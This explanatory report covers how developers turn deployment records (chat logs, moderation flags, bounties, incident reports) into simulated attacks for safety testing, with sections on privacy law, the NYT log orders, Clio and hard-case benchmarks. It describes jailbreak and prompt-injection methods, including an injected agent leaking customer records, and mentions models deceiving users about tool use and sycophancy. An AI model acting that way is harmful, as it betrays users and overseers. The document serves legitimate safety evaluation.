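# Using records of real AI use to build simulated attacks for safety testing

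## What an attack distribution is and what a live deployment records

AI developers routinely use simulated attacks to test a model's safety before they release it. Testers, or other AI models, play people who want harmful help or who want to turn the model against its own user. The developer uses the results to fix weaknesses and to decide whether the model is ready. Testers write some of these attacks by hand and generate others by machine. Increasingly, they also draw on records of deployment, meaning the period and the products in which a model serves real users. These records contain what people actually typed, which testers can't fully invent. But nobody designed the records as a sample of attacks, so how well they represent attacks depends heavily on which people they include.

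### Chat models, agents and how people attack them

A chat model is a large language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives) that replies to a person's messages. The company that runs the product usually puts standing instructions, called the system prompt, before the conversation, and the model bases each reply on both. An AI agent is the same kind of model run in a loop. The model writes a command for a tool such as a web browser. Software runs the command and adds the result to the text the model reads before its next step. Unlike a chat model, which can only write text, an agent can therefore send an email or change a file.

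Developers train these models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help building a weapon. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make the model comply anyway. In its taxonomy of attacks, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts hand-made jailbreaks into two families. One puts a request into a form the model can read but its safety training never covered. The other exploits a conflict between two things the model learned to do in training, typically follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

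In a prompt injection, the attacker is someone other than the user. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* describes a third party who plants malicious instructions in material that the model reads, and compares the trick to a phishing email. NIST attributes the weakness to the design of language models, which receive data and instructions through the same channel, so a sentence on a web page can work as a command. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* gives the example of an agent that is supposed to summarise customer records but sends out the raw records after reading planted text. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* points out that an attacker needs both a way to influence the agent and an action that can do damage. The problem therefore grew as models were given tools.

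Misuse is a user's attempt to get harmful help from a model, whether through a jailbreak or by simply asking. Misbehaviour is a fault in the model's output or actions, whatever the user intended. A jailbreak attempt that the model refuses is therefore misuse without misbehaviour, while a model that deceives an honest user about its use of a tool has misbehaved without any misuse. The OpenAI study *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tracks both this kind of deception and forbidden content.

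The scale of use is a reason to simulate attacks rather than wait to learn from real ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) puts ChatGPT's audience at 700 million people a week. If each person had one conversation in the first week, a fault that occurs once in 100,000 conversations would occur 7,000 times. The report adds that repairs after deployment are difficult because they disrupt the services that depend on the model.

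### Shares of attacks, and three quantities that people confuse

An attack distribution describes the kinds of attack that a deployed model meets and the share of all attacks that each kind makes up. Four features fix the kind:

- The goal is what the attacker wants, such as malware or a threatening letter.
- The tactic is a reusable way of framing the request, separable from the request itself. Role-play is a tactic, and so is asking with no disguise at all.
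- The context is the product, the language, the earlier conversation and the tools within the model's reach.
- Persistence is how many times the attacker tries, and whether each try builds on the one before.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a formal definition of an attack distribution. Its "probabilistic threat model" consists of a rule for what counts as success, a probability distribution over the attacker's goals, and a set of conditions covering the attacker's resources, information and constraints. The model assigns probabilities only to the goals, and the researcher fixes everything else, which suits a laboratory comparison of two jailbreak methods. A forecast of real attacks also needs probabilities for tactics, contexts and persistence, because real attackers vary all of them.

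Even a perfect attack distribution doesn't show how many attacks there are, how often they succeed or how much harm they do. If people make N attempts, and attacks of kind a have share q(a), success probability s(a) and average harm per success h(a), then the expected number of successes is N × Σ q(a)s(a) and the expected harm is N × Σ q(a)s(a)h(a). Most published figures cover only the success probability, s(a).

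Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that attackers use only two tactics against a model. The common tactic makes up 90% of attempts and succeeds 1% of the time, while the rare one makes up 10% and succeeds 20% of the time. Out of 1,000 real attempts, 900 use the common tactic and produce 9 successes, and 100 use the rare tactic and produce 20, so the real success rate is 2.9%. A tester who writes 500 attacks of each type gets 5 successes from the common tactic and 100 from the rare one, and reports a rate of 10.5%. The tester measured each tactic's success rate correctly but gave the two equal weight, which anyone who knows their real shares can correct.

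Wrong weights can inflate the measured success rate of attacks and, worse, make a model seem safer when it has become less safe. Suppose that in the next version of the model the common tactic succeeds 3% of the time and the rare one 15%. The success rate on the evenly split test falls from 10.5% to 9%, so the developer concludes that the model has improved, even though the real success rate has risen from 2.9% to 4.2%.

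The 2.9% success rate also doesn't measure danger. If those 1,000 attempts arrived among a million conversations, about 3 conversations in 100,000 contained a successful attack. If the rare tactic mostly yields rude jokes and the common one mostly yields working malware, the common tactic's 9 successes matter more than the rare tactic's 20. In practice, an attack can succeed without doing much harm. AI companies that investigated influence operations that had used their models to generate text found little evidence that people widely shared it, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

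Repeated tries complicate the middle quantity, because an "attack success rate" in the research literature usually counts goals rather than tries, and a goal counts as achieved if any one of the allowed tries works. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the chance of at least one success in K independent tries as 1 − (1 − p)^K, where p is the chance of success on each try. At p = 1% and K = 90, that is about 60%. The average p across requests is not enough for this calculation. If every request has a 1% chance per try, 90 tries get about 60% of requests through. If one request in a hundred always works and the others never do, the average is still 1%, but 90 tries get only 1% of requests through.

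Real models seem to fall somewhere in between. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 undisguised harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, a small open-weight model from 2023, 100 times each. An AI grader (a model with fixed instructions for labelling responses) counted half of the requests as successful attacks, although some of the answers were incoherent or off-topic. In effect, a model is more vulnerable to a user who asks a hundred times than to one who gives up after one refusal.

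The choice of grader can outweigh all of these effects. In the same study, translating requests into languages with little training data succeeded 96.0% of the time when success meant that no stock refusal phrase appeared, but only 2.7% of the time when it meant that the AI grader rated the answer specific and convincing. In 31 of 50 supposed successes on one model, the model merely translated the request back into English. False alarms distort the measured rate most when true successes are rare. Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected measured rate as the grader's hit rate times the true success rate, plus its false-alarm rate times the true failure rate. A grader that catches 90% of successes and wrongly flags 5% of failures would turn the example's true rate of 2.9% into a measured rate of 7.5%.

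### What a deployment leaves behind

No single record contains an attack distribution. A deployment leaves six main kinds of record, and they cover different people.

Conversation logs come closest, because they hold attacks and ordinary requests in the proportions in which they arrived, though only for the people in the log. The 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations that Williams and colleagues analysed came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The team excluded Temporary Chats, conversations with attached files, employees, the Enterprise product for businesses, the programming agent Codex, and the API, through which other companies' software calls the model. The sample misses attackers who decline data sharing or run scripts against the API, as well as anyone who runs an open-weight model at home.

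Outside researchers work with public collections of conversations. WildChat gave people free access to ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024 in return for permission to publish their anonymised chats. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) pools more than 2 million conversations from several sources to study how elaborate jailbreaks are. Even a collection this large probably includes few conversations from careful criminals, who are unlikely to volunteer them.

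Moderation flags are marks an automatic classifier puts on messages that seem to break the rules. In 2022, OpenAI was already training such classifiers on production traffic, the conversations its deployed models handled. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) give two reasons in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*. Undesired content was rare in the prompts they sampled, with 0.04% including self-harm and 0.017% including hateful content with threats. Classifiers trained on public datasets also did badly on real traffic, where texts were longer and often contained worked examples for the model to follow.

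The team therefore drew a large random sample of production data, masked personal details and scored every item with its current classifier. It then sent human labellers a random stream, a stream of high-scoring items and a stream of items on which the classifier was least certain. This method captured up to 22 times as many undesired samples as random sampling, but only the random stream kept the proportions of real traffic. Flagged items alone include the attacks that the classifier already recognises and innocent messages that resemble them, but they omit attacks disguised well enough to evade it.

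User feedback, such as a thumbs-down or a complaint, comes from people who are dissatisfied and choose to report it. It is a fair source of information about wrong answers and needless refusals. It is nearly useless for finding misuse, because a person who gets forbidden instructions has no reason to complain. Victims of a prompt injection might complain if they notice it.

When a company's investigators catch an abuser, they close the account and sometimes publish a threat report on what its owner was doing. These records can include information that a chat log lacks, because investigators may trace how the output was used outside the chat, as they did with the influence operations. However, bans and threat reports cover only people who were caught. Someone who spreads a project over several accounts or several companies' models is harder to detect, and one closed account may represent a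 single attempt or thousands.

Bug-bounty submissions have nearly the opposite bias. In a bug bounty, a developer pays outsiders who find weaknesses. OpenAI, for example, offers rewards for new routes to prompt injection. Paying for novelty attracts skilled people and steers them away from the well-known tricks that probably make up most real attempts. Criminals who profit from a weakness also have good reason not to submit it.

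Incident reports, finally, describe cases in which a system failed or someone misused it in a potentially harmful way, and they are the closest thing to a record of harm. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites the Stanford AI Index for 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, and calls such figures severe underestimates. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that people and institutions that lose money to AI-assisted fraud often keep quiet out of embarrassment. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) finds mandatory reporting narrow and fragmented across jurisdictions, and warns against treating sparse data as an absence of harm. The yearly counts are also not adjusted for the amount of AI use, so their rise could reflect more harm per conversation, more conversations or more people filing reports.

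### Finding failures and forecasting them

A bounty submission and a random page of logs are useful for different purposes. Williams and colleagues distinguish stress-testing a model in situations that rarely arise from predicting which faults it will show in deployment and how often.

One successful attack is enough to show that a model can fail. Chouldechova and colleagues call this sort of red-teaming, in which people deliberately hunt for weaknesses, an "existence proof". For this purpose, it makes sense to test cases where failure is likely, drawn from bounty reports, flagged messages or hard-case sets (test sets built from cases that models have already failed). But cases chosen this way don't show how often each kind of case occurs in real use. If a model fails on 60 of 100 prompts selected for their difficulty, the 60% reflects how the prompts were selected at least as much as it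 reflects the model.

The search also has to cover many settings of each attack. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) shows that the best single setting of an attack fails on prompts where other settings of the same attack can succeed. A developer who fixes only the failures counted in the best setting's success rate leaves those prompts open to attack.

Forecasting needs a sample that looks like real use, and the most direct way to get one is deployment simulation, which replays real conversations through an unreleased model. Such a sample is poorly suited to finding rare attacks. At the rate Markov and colleagues observed, 10,000 random prompts would contain about two hateful threats. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) says its simulations could not be expected to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages,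 and presents the method as a complement to red-teaming.

Testers can also use a test designed to find failures to make forecasts if they know how likely each case was to enter the test. They can then adjust the results to reflect how common each kind of case is in real use, as in the two-tactic example. A company can calculate these probabilities for messages selected because a classifier scored them highly, but nobody knows them for bounty submissions or banned accounts.

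## Privacy and consent when conversations are reused for testing

A developer who wants realistic tests has to store conversations that people wrote for their own purposes, and these include medical worries, legal disputes and employers' source code. Training on a conversation changes the model's parameters (the numbers it has learned), so the model might later repeat parts of the text to a stranger. Testing avoids this risk because it doesn't change the parameters. But a test set is only useful for comparing models if the developer keeps it for a long time, and employees or other models have to read it to judge the results.

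### What users agree to

The companies' terms mostly treat consumers and businesses differently. According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), consumers can choose in ChatGPT's settings whether OpenAI uses their chats to improve the product, while the company doesn't train on business data by default. If a consumer deletes a chat, OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days, unless the company has to keep it for legal or security reasons. OpenAI removes API inputs and outputs from its logs after 30 days, and it never logs traffic from business customers who have a zero-data-retention agreement.

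Anthropic's default in 2024 was not to train its generative models on users' conversations, as Tamkin, McCain and colleagues noted in *Clio* (2024). In August 2025, it loosened that default by announcing consumer terms that asked users to choose whether to allow training. Under those terms, it keeps data for up to five years if users allow training and for 30 days if they don't. It revised its privacy policy again in September 2026, and ConductAtlas, a website that tracks such documents, still lists an opt-out from training in the account settings.

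Opting out of training protects users less when their conversations look like misuse. Anthropic says its Trust and Safety team may review any conversation flagged for violating its usage policy. Under the 2025 terms, it could keep a flagged conversation for up to two years and use it for safety research even if the user had opted out of training. As of 2025, Google's terms for its Gemini app let it keep chats for up to three years if human reviewers had read them, even after the user deleted them.

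Developers therefore have the most freedom to reuse the conversations that an attack test most needs, and the least freedom to reuse business traffic, where companies give agents access to real tools. Anthropic analyses some traffic from its own API for safety investigations, but Tamkin and colleagues say it excludes certain accounts, such as those of trusted organisations with zero-retention agreements.

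### Purpose limitation and legitimate interest

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires a legal ground for every use of personal data, regardless of a company's terms. One ground is consent. Another is legitimate interest, which a company can rely on if it has a real and lawful interest, needs the data to pursue it, and can show that the rights of the people concerned don't outweigh it.

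The second condition is harder to meet than it looks, because a company doesn't need real conversations if invented ones would test a model equally well. Evidence that real traffic exposes faults that written tests miss is therefore part of the legal case for using it. For the third condition, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, said in a December 2024 opinion on AI models that users' reasonable expectations matter. People probably expect a chatbot company to look for abuse, but they are less likely to expect it to use a conversation about their illness to test several future models.

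Purpose limitation, a separate requirement, means that a company must collect data for stated purposes and can't later use them in ways incompatible with those purposes. Without fresh consent, compatibility depends on the link between the old and new purposes, the setting in which people gave the data, how sensitive the data are, the consequences for those people and the safeguards. Fixing a fault in a chatbot is close to the purpose of running it, but selling the test set to another developer is not. Scientific research with suitable safeguards legally counts as compatible, though a company would have to show that its product testing is research.

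The GDPR gives stronger protection to information about a person's health, sexuality, religion or political opinions, all of which people type into chatbots. Legitimate interest alone is not enough to process it. The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous data, however, so developers have a strong incentive to remove identifying details until the records count as anonymous.

### The New York Times orders

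In the United States, a copyright lawsuit has complicated both the deletion and the anonymisation of chat logs. The New York Times sued OpenAI in 2023 over its use of news articles. Willison (2025) reported that in May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted, including temporary chats and API outputs. She wanted to know whether deleted chats contained a disproportionate share of the evidence of infringement, according to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025).

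OpenAI says the order covered its Free, Plus, Pro and Team products and API customers without a zero-retention agreement, but not its Enterprise or Edu products. So for more than four months, deleting a chat in a covered product didn't remove it from OpenAI's systems.

OpenAI's duty to preserve new data ended on 26 September 2025. It still had to keep data saved between April and September, except conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. Only a small legal and security team can access this archive, and OpenAI can use it only to meet its legal obligations. The order therefore created a large store of deleted conversations that safety testers can't use.

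In July 2025, the plaintiffs also asked for 120 million of the logs, and OpenAI offered 20 million de-identified ones instead, according to National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). In October, OpenAI proposed to search those 20 million itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work. Judge Wang ordered the company to produce the whole sample, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision in January 2026.

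Stein considered three safeguards sufficient: reducing the logs from tens of billions to 20 million, de-identifying them, and restricting what the lawyers could do with the data through a protective order. He also noted that users had given OpenAI their data voluntarily. His reasoning matters for testing because any archive a developer keeps for its own evaluations could become evidence in somebody else's lawsuit.

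The parties then argued over how much text OpenAI had removed. Judge Wang called the redactions "frankly mindboggling" and told the company to redo them and remove less text, as Whitford and Rubenfeld (2026) reported in *Volume of redactions in ChatGPT discovery logs ‘mindboggling,’ US judge says*. In July 2026, the plaintiffs asked for sanctions. They alleged that about 19 billion automatic redactions had left the sample nearly unusable, according to Darth Sahara (2026) in *OpenAI оказалась под угрозой жёстких санкций из-за сокрытия улик*. That would be about 950 redactions per conversation. OpenAI denies the accusations. In August, Moreno (2026) reported in *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* that the company had asked the judge to reject the request.

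Redacting logs protects people's privacy but can also remove what makes a jailbreak work. Jailbreaks often depend on details such as an invented employer or a long back story, and software that looks for personal information can't easily tell an invented employer from a real one.

### Why text without names can still identify people

De-identification software typically looks for names, email addresses, phone numbers and account numbers. A CV with these removed still lists the person's schools, employers and dates, and that combination may fit only one person. A reader who already knows some of the details can match the record to the person and learn the rest. Techdirt's *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* made this objection to the court's reliance on anonymisation.

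Personal details also appear in conversations where few people would expect them. In *Trust No Bot*, Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024) studied WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and found personally identifying information in 48% of translation requests and 16% of code-editing requests. They also found that searching for identifiers misses sensitive subjects such as sexual preferences and drug habits.

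Tamkin and colleagues used a narrower measure. They had a model rate 5,000 conversations from Anthropic's Claude.ai on a five-point scale, where the two worst scores meant the text could identify an individual, a small group or a specific organisation. About 10% of the raw conversations received one of those scores.

Attack prompts carry an extra privacy risk because people share them. If someone posts a jailbreak on a forum and also uses it in a chat, anyone who sees the prompt in a published test set can search for the exact wording, find the forum account and attribute the rest of the conversation to its owner. Rewriting the prompt would prevent this, but the rewritten version may no longer work on the model.

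### Clio: descriptions in place of conversations

Clio, which Anthropic built to study how people use its model Claude, tries to avoid the problem by showing analysts descriptions of groups of conversations instead of the conversations themselves. Tamkin and colleagues describe how it works:

1. A model reads each conversation and extracts "facets", or attributes, such as the topic or the task the user wants done. Ordinary code calculates simple ones, such as the number of turns. The model has instructions to leave out private details.
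2. Software converts each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. A standard algorithm called k-means then sorts the summaries into groups.
3. Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
4. A model reads samples from each remaining group and writes a title and description, again without private details.
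5. Another model audits the descriptions and removes any group whose description still contains private information. Clio arranges the rest into a hierarchy that analysts can browse.

To test accuracy, the team generated 19,476 artificial conversations in 15 languages, spread over 20 known topics. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a second set about harmful subjects, its accuracy fell to 84%. The team attributes part of the drop to the model's evasiveness, which affected both Clio's work and the quality of the artificial conversations. Clio is therefore probably less accurate when used to look for misuse than the 94% figure suggests.

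In Clio's privacy test, the share of texts with one of the two worst scores fell from about 10% in raw conversations to about 1.5% after the first summary. None of the final group descriptions scored that badly. A model gave these scores. It had been 98% accurate on 1,237 test descriptions, but the team had inserted fictional private details for that test. The result is good evidence that Clio removes names and obvious identifiers, but weaker evidence that a determined person with outside knowledge couldn't recognise someone.

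When Anthropic uses Clio to look for misuse, it switches off some of these protections. It drops the minimum group sizes and the final audit, and lets authorised staff link the results to individual accounts. In this mode, Clio found a network of automated accounts generating keywords to push pages up search rankings. No single conversation broke the rules, so a classifier that judged each conversation separately would have missed it. Clio also found many accounts using an identical, elaborate prompt to obtain sexually explicit role-play, and others reselling access to Claude.

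Clio can also show where a company's automatic misuse classifiers fail. Tamkin and colleagues compared how often the classifiers flagged each group of conversations with how worrying a model judged the group to be. The two measures agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.71, but the classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text. They also flagged only 31% of conversations in a group about unconstrained fictional role-play with sensitive themes. Each gap suggests a category of attack to test, but Clio produces only descriptions, so a person or model still has to write the prompts.

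Clio's main limitation as a source of attacks is that it looks for patterns across many conversations. Tamkin and colleagues say it isn't useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse.

### Letting outsiders ask the questions

In 2026, Anthropic let outside researchers use the same tool, by then renamed Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes the arrangement. The Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford and the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford each studied about 250,000 Claude.ai conversations. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, studied about 250,000 from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. All the conversations came from consumer accounts in April and May 2026. The Claude Code users had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models.

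The researchers wrote the questions, such as whether the model pushed back on the user, and tested them on WildChat. Anthropic's legal and privacy teams then reviewed the plans, and the company ran the analyses on its own servers. Its staff read every group description before passing the results to the researchers, who never saw the conversations themselves.

Anthropic removed or altered less than 4% of the groups in each study, which accounted for between 2.96% and 4.28% of conversations. It shared most descriptions of misuse but withheld those that explained how users got around its safeguards. Withholding them was probably sensible for data it was about to publish, but it removed the information an outside tester would want most.

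The contracts left the researchers free to publish findings that embarrassed Anthropic, but the researchers were less able to check the evidence independently. Anthropic acknowledges that badly worded questions can produce misleading categories, and that these errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations. Some questions that had worked on WildChat, which contains more casual and creative use, gave misleading results on Claude traffic. Anthropic withdrew all the results for one Oxford question because it suspected this kind of error.

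The results are also poor evidence of how common misuse is. If the model is asked what went wrong in each conversation and has no option to answer "nothing", it finds a fault in every one. The instructions for writing descriptions also favour naming harmful behaviour clearly, so a group's title can sound worse than its typical conversation. Anthropic advises against using these groups to measure prevalence and recommends classifiers with fixed categories instead.

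To test privacy, Anthropic gave the results to specialists at Imperial College London, who had two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credits to try to identify users. They couldn't identify any, but they linked one group to a popular open-source project because the group's description had kept some of the project's distinctive wording. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users per group substantially, which should improve privacy but will also remove more of the unusual behaviour.

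### Differential privacy and the attack that one person wrote

A failed attempt to identify people shows only that one team, with certain tools and knowledge, didn't succeed. Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee that holds whatever an attacker knows. Let M be a procedure with some randomness in it, such as one that counts topics and adds noise to the totals. Let D and D′ be two datasets that are identical except that one contains a particular user's data and the other doesn't. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

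Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Adding or removing one person's data can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. A smaller ε means stronger privacy. This limit also makes the guarantee awkward for anyone collecting attacks.

Suppose one user invents a new jailbreak, and a differentially private procedure would have had a one-in-a-million chance of producing it without that user's data. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, including the data raises the chance to at most 2.7 in a million. The guarantee therefore prevents the procedure from reliably passing the attack on to testers, since that would reveal that the user was in the dataset. If ten users had the same idea, the limit would be e^10 in a million, or about 2.2%. With more users, the limit soon becomes too high to matter, but the procedure still might not produce the attack.

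It also matters whether the guarantee covers one conversation or one user. If it covers a user, it hides that person's contribution even if they tried the attack a thousand times.

Clio's minimum group sizes don't guarantee differential privacy. Someone who knew about every other conversation in a group could learn about the last one by seeing whether the group passed the threshold. Anthropic considered a related attack, in which an outsider plants conversations to influence the groups, and judged it possible but far too difficult for the reward. Tamkin and colleagues say they didn't use differential privacy because it is hard to apply to rich written descriptions. Google researchers have since attempted it in *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), which adds noise to the grouping step and has a model write summaries from privately selected keywords.

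Another approach is to generate artificial conversations that resemble the real ones. Yue, Inan and colleagues (2023), in *Synthetic Text Generation with Differential Privacy*, fine-tuned a language model on private text, then used it to write new examples. The training method limits how much each training example can change the model and adds noise to every update. On tasks that depend mainly on common patterns, the resulting text was nearly as useful as text from a model trained without these protections.

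Differentially private training affects rare patterns more than common ones. An unusual example has to change the model a lot to have any effect, and the method limits how much each example can change it, then adds noise. Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, found that this kind of training reduced accuracy more for groups with little data. Their experiments didn't involve jailbreaks, but the same mechanism should preserve a role-play trick used by thousands of people and lose one that a single expert recently invented.

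Differential privacy restricts only what a procedure releases, so a small authorised team can still read rare attacks, test models against them and publish totals with random noise added. Outsiders then have to trust the developer's account of the rare attacks, which may matter most.

### Reusing flagged conversations without fresh consent

Supporters of reuse can point out that asking attackers for permission would ruin the sample. Most would refuse, and the request would warn them that the company had noticed them. A right to immediate deletion would have a similar effect, since people with something to hide would use it most. That possibility led Judge Wang to order that deleted chats be preserved. The terms also tell users that staff may review flagged conversations. The people an attack would harm, such as the targets of a fraud, never had a chance to consent to anything.

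This argument applies only if flagged conversations come from attackers, and many don't. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 conversations are misuse, and that a classifier catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It would flag 90 conversations that are misuse and 999 that aren't, so about 92% of the flagged conversations would come from people who had done nothing wrong.

Some of these innocent conversations reveal an unusual amount about the user. Tamkin and colleagues found that Anthropic's classifiers often flagged requests for help with CVs, possibly because CVs contain a lot of personal information. A classifier for self-harm will also flag people in crisis, who haven't attacked anyone and whose messages are health data under EU law.

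Opponents also object to the change of purpose. Judge Stein was right that users typed their messages voluntarily, but they did so to get an answer. Reading a conversation to decide whether to close an account is a use that ends once the decision is made. Adding it to a test set can mean keeping it for years, showing it to contractors and perhaps handing it to lawyers in an unrelated case.

The case for reuse is therefore strongest when a person has confirmed the misuse and someone has rewritten the prompt to leave out the user's details. It is weakest for raw conversations that only a classifier has flagged, and for anything about self-harm. Requiring human confirmation would keep most of the CVs out of the test set, but a stranger would have to read them first.

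## Test sets built from cases that models have already failed

Developers can store a conversation in which a model went wrong and run each new model on it to check whether the fault is gone. A hard-case set made from such conversations costs little to rerun and targets known weaknesses. However, people can easily misread its scores, because the conversations were chosen because a model had already failed in them.

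### How a failure becomes a test

Failures are slow to find because they are rare in ordinary traffic. Markov and colleagues showed that classifier scores help. OpenAI has also had reasoning models (models that work through a problem in writing before they answer) search old ChatGPT conversations for ones in which the user's mood got worse, then judge whether something ChatGPT did wrong might explain the change. These conversations were about twice as likely as usual to contain a breach of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour. If breaches are rare, most of these conversations still contain none. The method also misses failures that please the user, such as flattery or a successful jailbreak.

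The developer then decides which cases to keep. Variants of one popular jailbreak could fill the whole set, so the developer has to remove near-copies. Careful labelling is also expensive. OpenAI has built a tool called LASER that combines simple statistical classifiers with reasoning models to pick out the conversations most worth evaluating.

Labelling means deciding which rule the old response broke. The developer keeps only the part of the conversation before that response, called the prefix, so that the new model can write its own response. The grader needs instructions that fit any response the new model might write.

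Finally, the developer freezes the prompts, the rules and the grader, so that a change in the score comes from the model or from chance. New failures can still go into a later edition. For example, OpenAI wrote new tests after limited internal use of a model exposed unwanted behaviour that existing tests had missed.

### OpenAI's Production Benchmarks

OpenAI introduced its best-known hard-case set, the Production Benchmarks, in 2025. Its older set of requests for forbidden content had become saturated, meaning that recent models got nearly everything right and the scores no longer showed small differences in safety. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI's report on its tests of that model, describes the replacement as harder and based on conversations representative of production data. Both sets cover several languages, but only the new one consists largely of long exchanges.

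According to later system cards, OpenAI built the set around cases in which its existing models "were not yet giving ideal responses". A model grades each new response, and the score is the share of responses that don't break the relevant policy. OpenAI runs the test without the classifiers and other safeguards it uses in its products.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) reports, for seven models, the percentage of responses that broke no policy. Sol, Terra and Luna are the large, medium and small versions of GPT-5.6, and the older models are the "Thinking" versions.

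| Category | 5.1 | 5.2 | 5.4 | 5.5 | 5.6 Sol | 5.6 Terra | 5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent illicit behaviour | 95.5 | 97.5 | 97.1 | 94.0 | 93.4 | 95.2 | 94.0 |
| Nonviolent illicit behaviour | 99.0 | 99.3 | 100 | 98.7 | 98.7 | 99.0 | 99.3 |
| Extremism | 100 | 100 | 100 | 92.5 | 96.2 | 98.1 | 98.1 |
| Hate | 80.8 | 92.7 | 94.3 | 100 | 98.2 | 100 | 100 |
| Self-harm | 92.6 | 96.1 | 98.7 | 91.7 | 94.5 | 96.2 | 95.4 |
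| Gore | 80.0 | 87.7 | 83.1 | 80.0 | 70.8 | 60.0 | 58.5 |
| Sexual | 93.3 | 94.0 | 93.3 | 94.4 | 94.8 | 96.6 | 94.4 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 91.6 | 94.8 | 96.6 | 93.8 | 97.3 | 97.4 | 97.4 |

OpenAI concludes that GPT-5.6 performs about as well as earlier models except on gore, which covers only graphic or gratuitously gory content. Every gore score matches a whole number of conversations out of 65, so that part of the set probably has only 65. If so, GPT-5.5 failed 13, Sol failed 19 and Luna failed 27. Chance could easily explain the difference between GPT-5.5 and Sol, but it is a much less likely explanation for the difference between GPT-5.5 and Luna.

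At the other end of the table, every model scored at least 98.7% on nonviolent illicit behaviour. This part of the set is close to saturated, even though OpenAI introduced the benchmark to replace a saturated test. The models may have improved, or OpenAI may have trained them on similar cases. Some of the original failures may also have been one-off accidents.

The published description of the set isn't detailed enough to choose between these explanations. OpenAI has documented where the conversations came from, the general rule for including them and how it scores the responses. The description leaves out how OpenAI searched for the conversations, which models had failed on them and whether a model had to fail more than once before a conversation was included.

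The set isn't completely fixed either. OpenAI merged its hate and harassment categories for the July card. It warns against comparing scores across cards because policies, graders and datasets change. It reruns older models for each new card, so the columns within one table are comparable, although the older models may also have changed since launch. In *GPT-5.6*, the blogger thezvi credits OpenAI with prompts that are often challenging, but complains that many of its measurements can't be compared with those in past cards.

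OpenAI still used the set for its next flagship. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, renames the score "safe completion rate" and counts the model's actions as well as its words. Astra matched or beat GPT-5.6 Sol on this and the card's other safety evaluations. The *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in October for GPT-6.1 Terra, also includes a section on challenging prompts.

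The July and September cards carry the same warning: "Error rates are not representative of average production traffic." For example, GPT-5.6 Sol failed 5.2% of the hard prompts about sexual content, but when OpenAI replayed a broad sample of ordinary conversations, it estimated that only 0.07% of Sol's responses would break the sexual-content policy. Compared with GPT-5.5, Sol did slightly better on the hard prompts but 40% worse in the replay.

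### Conversations that users sent to Anthropic

In December 2025, Anthropic reported on tests made from conversations that users had shared anonymously through the feedback button. In one set, people talked about mental health struggles, suicide or self-harm. The company gave a newer model the first part of each conversation and asked it to continue, a technique known as prefilling. The newer model reads the earlier replies as its own and tends to stay consistent with them, so it has to depart from them to give a good answer.

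Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time and Sonnet 4.5 73%, compared with 36% for the older Opus 4.1. The test measures whether a newer model can recover from an older one's mistakes, which could matter if someone returns to an old chat after the company has changed the model. Anthropic says the test doesn't measure how likely Claude is to respond well from the start of a conversation.

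Anthropic's easier tests of the same behaviour show why developers want hard cases. On single artificial messages with a clear risk, Opus 4.1 responded appropriately 97.2% of the time and Opus 4.5 98.6%. In longer artificial conversations, the scores were 56% and 86%. The gap was widest in the real conversations, although Opus 4.5 did better in those than in the longer artificial ones. The sets contain different cases, so they cannot simply be ranked by difficulty.

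A second feedback-button test covered sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear. Opus 4.5 corrected course 10% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 16.5% and the smaller Haiku 4.5 37%. Anthropic used a broad set of older conversations this time and didn't specifically filter for bad responses, so some conversations may have contained no sycophancy to correct. That makes the low scores harder to interpret.

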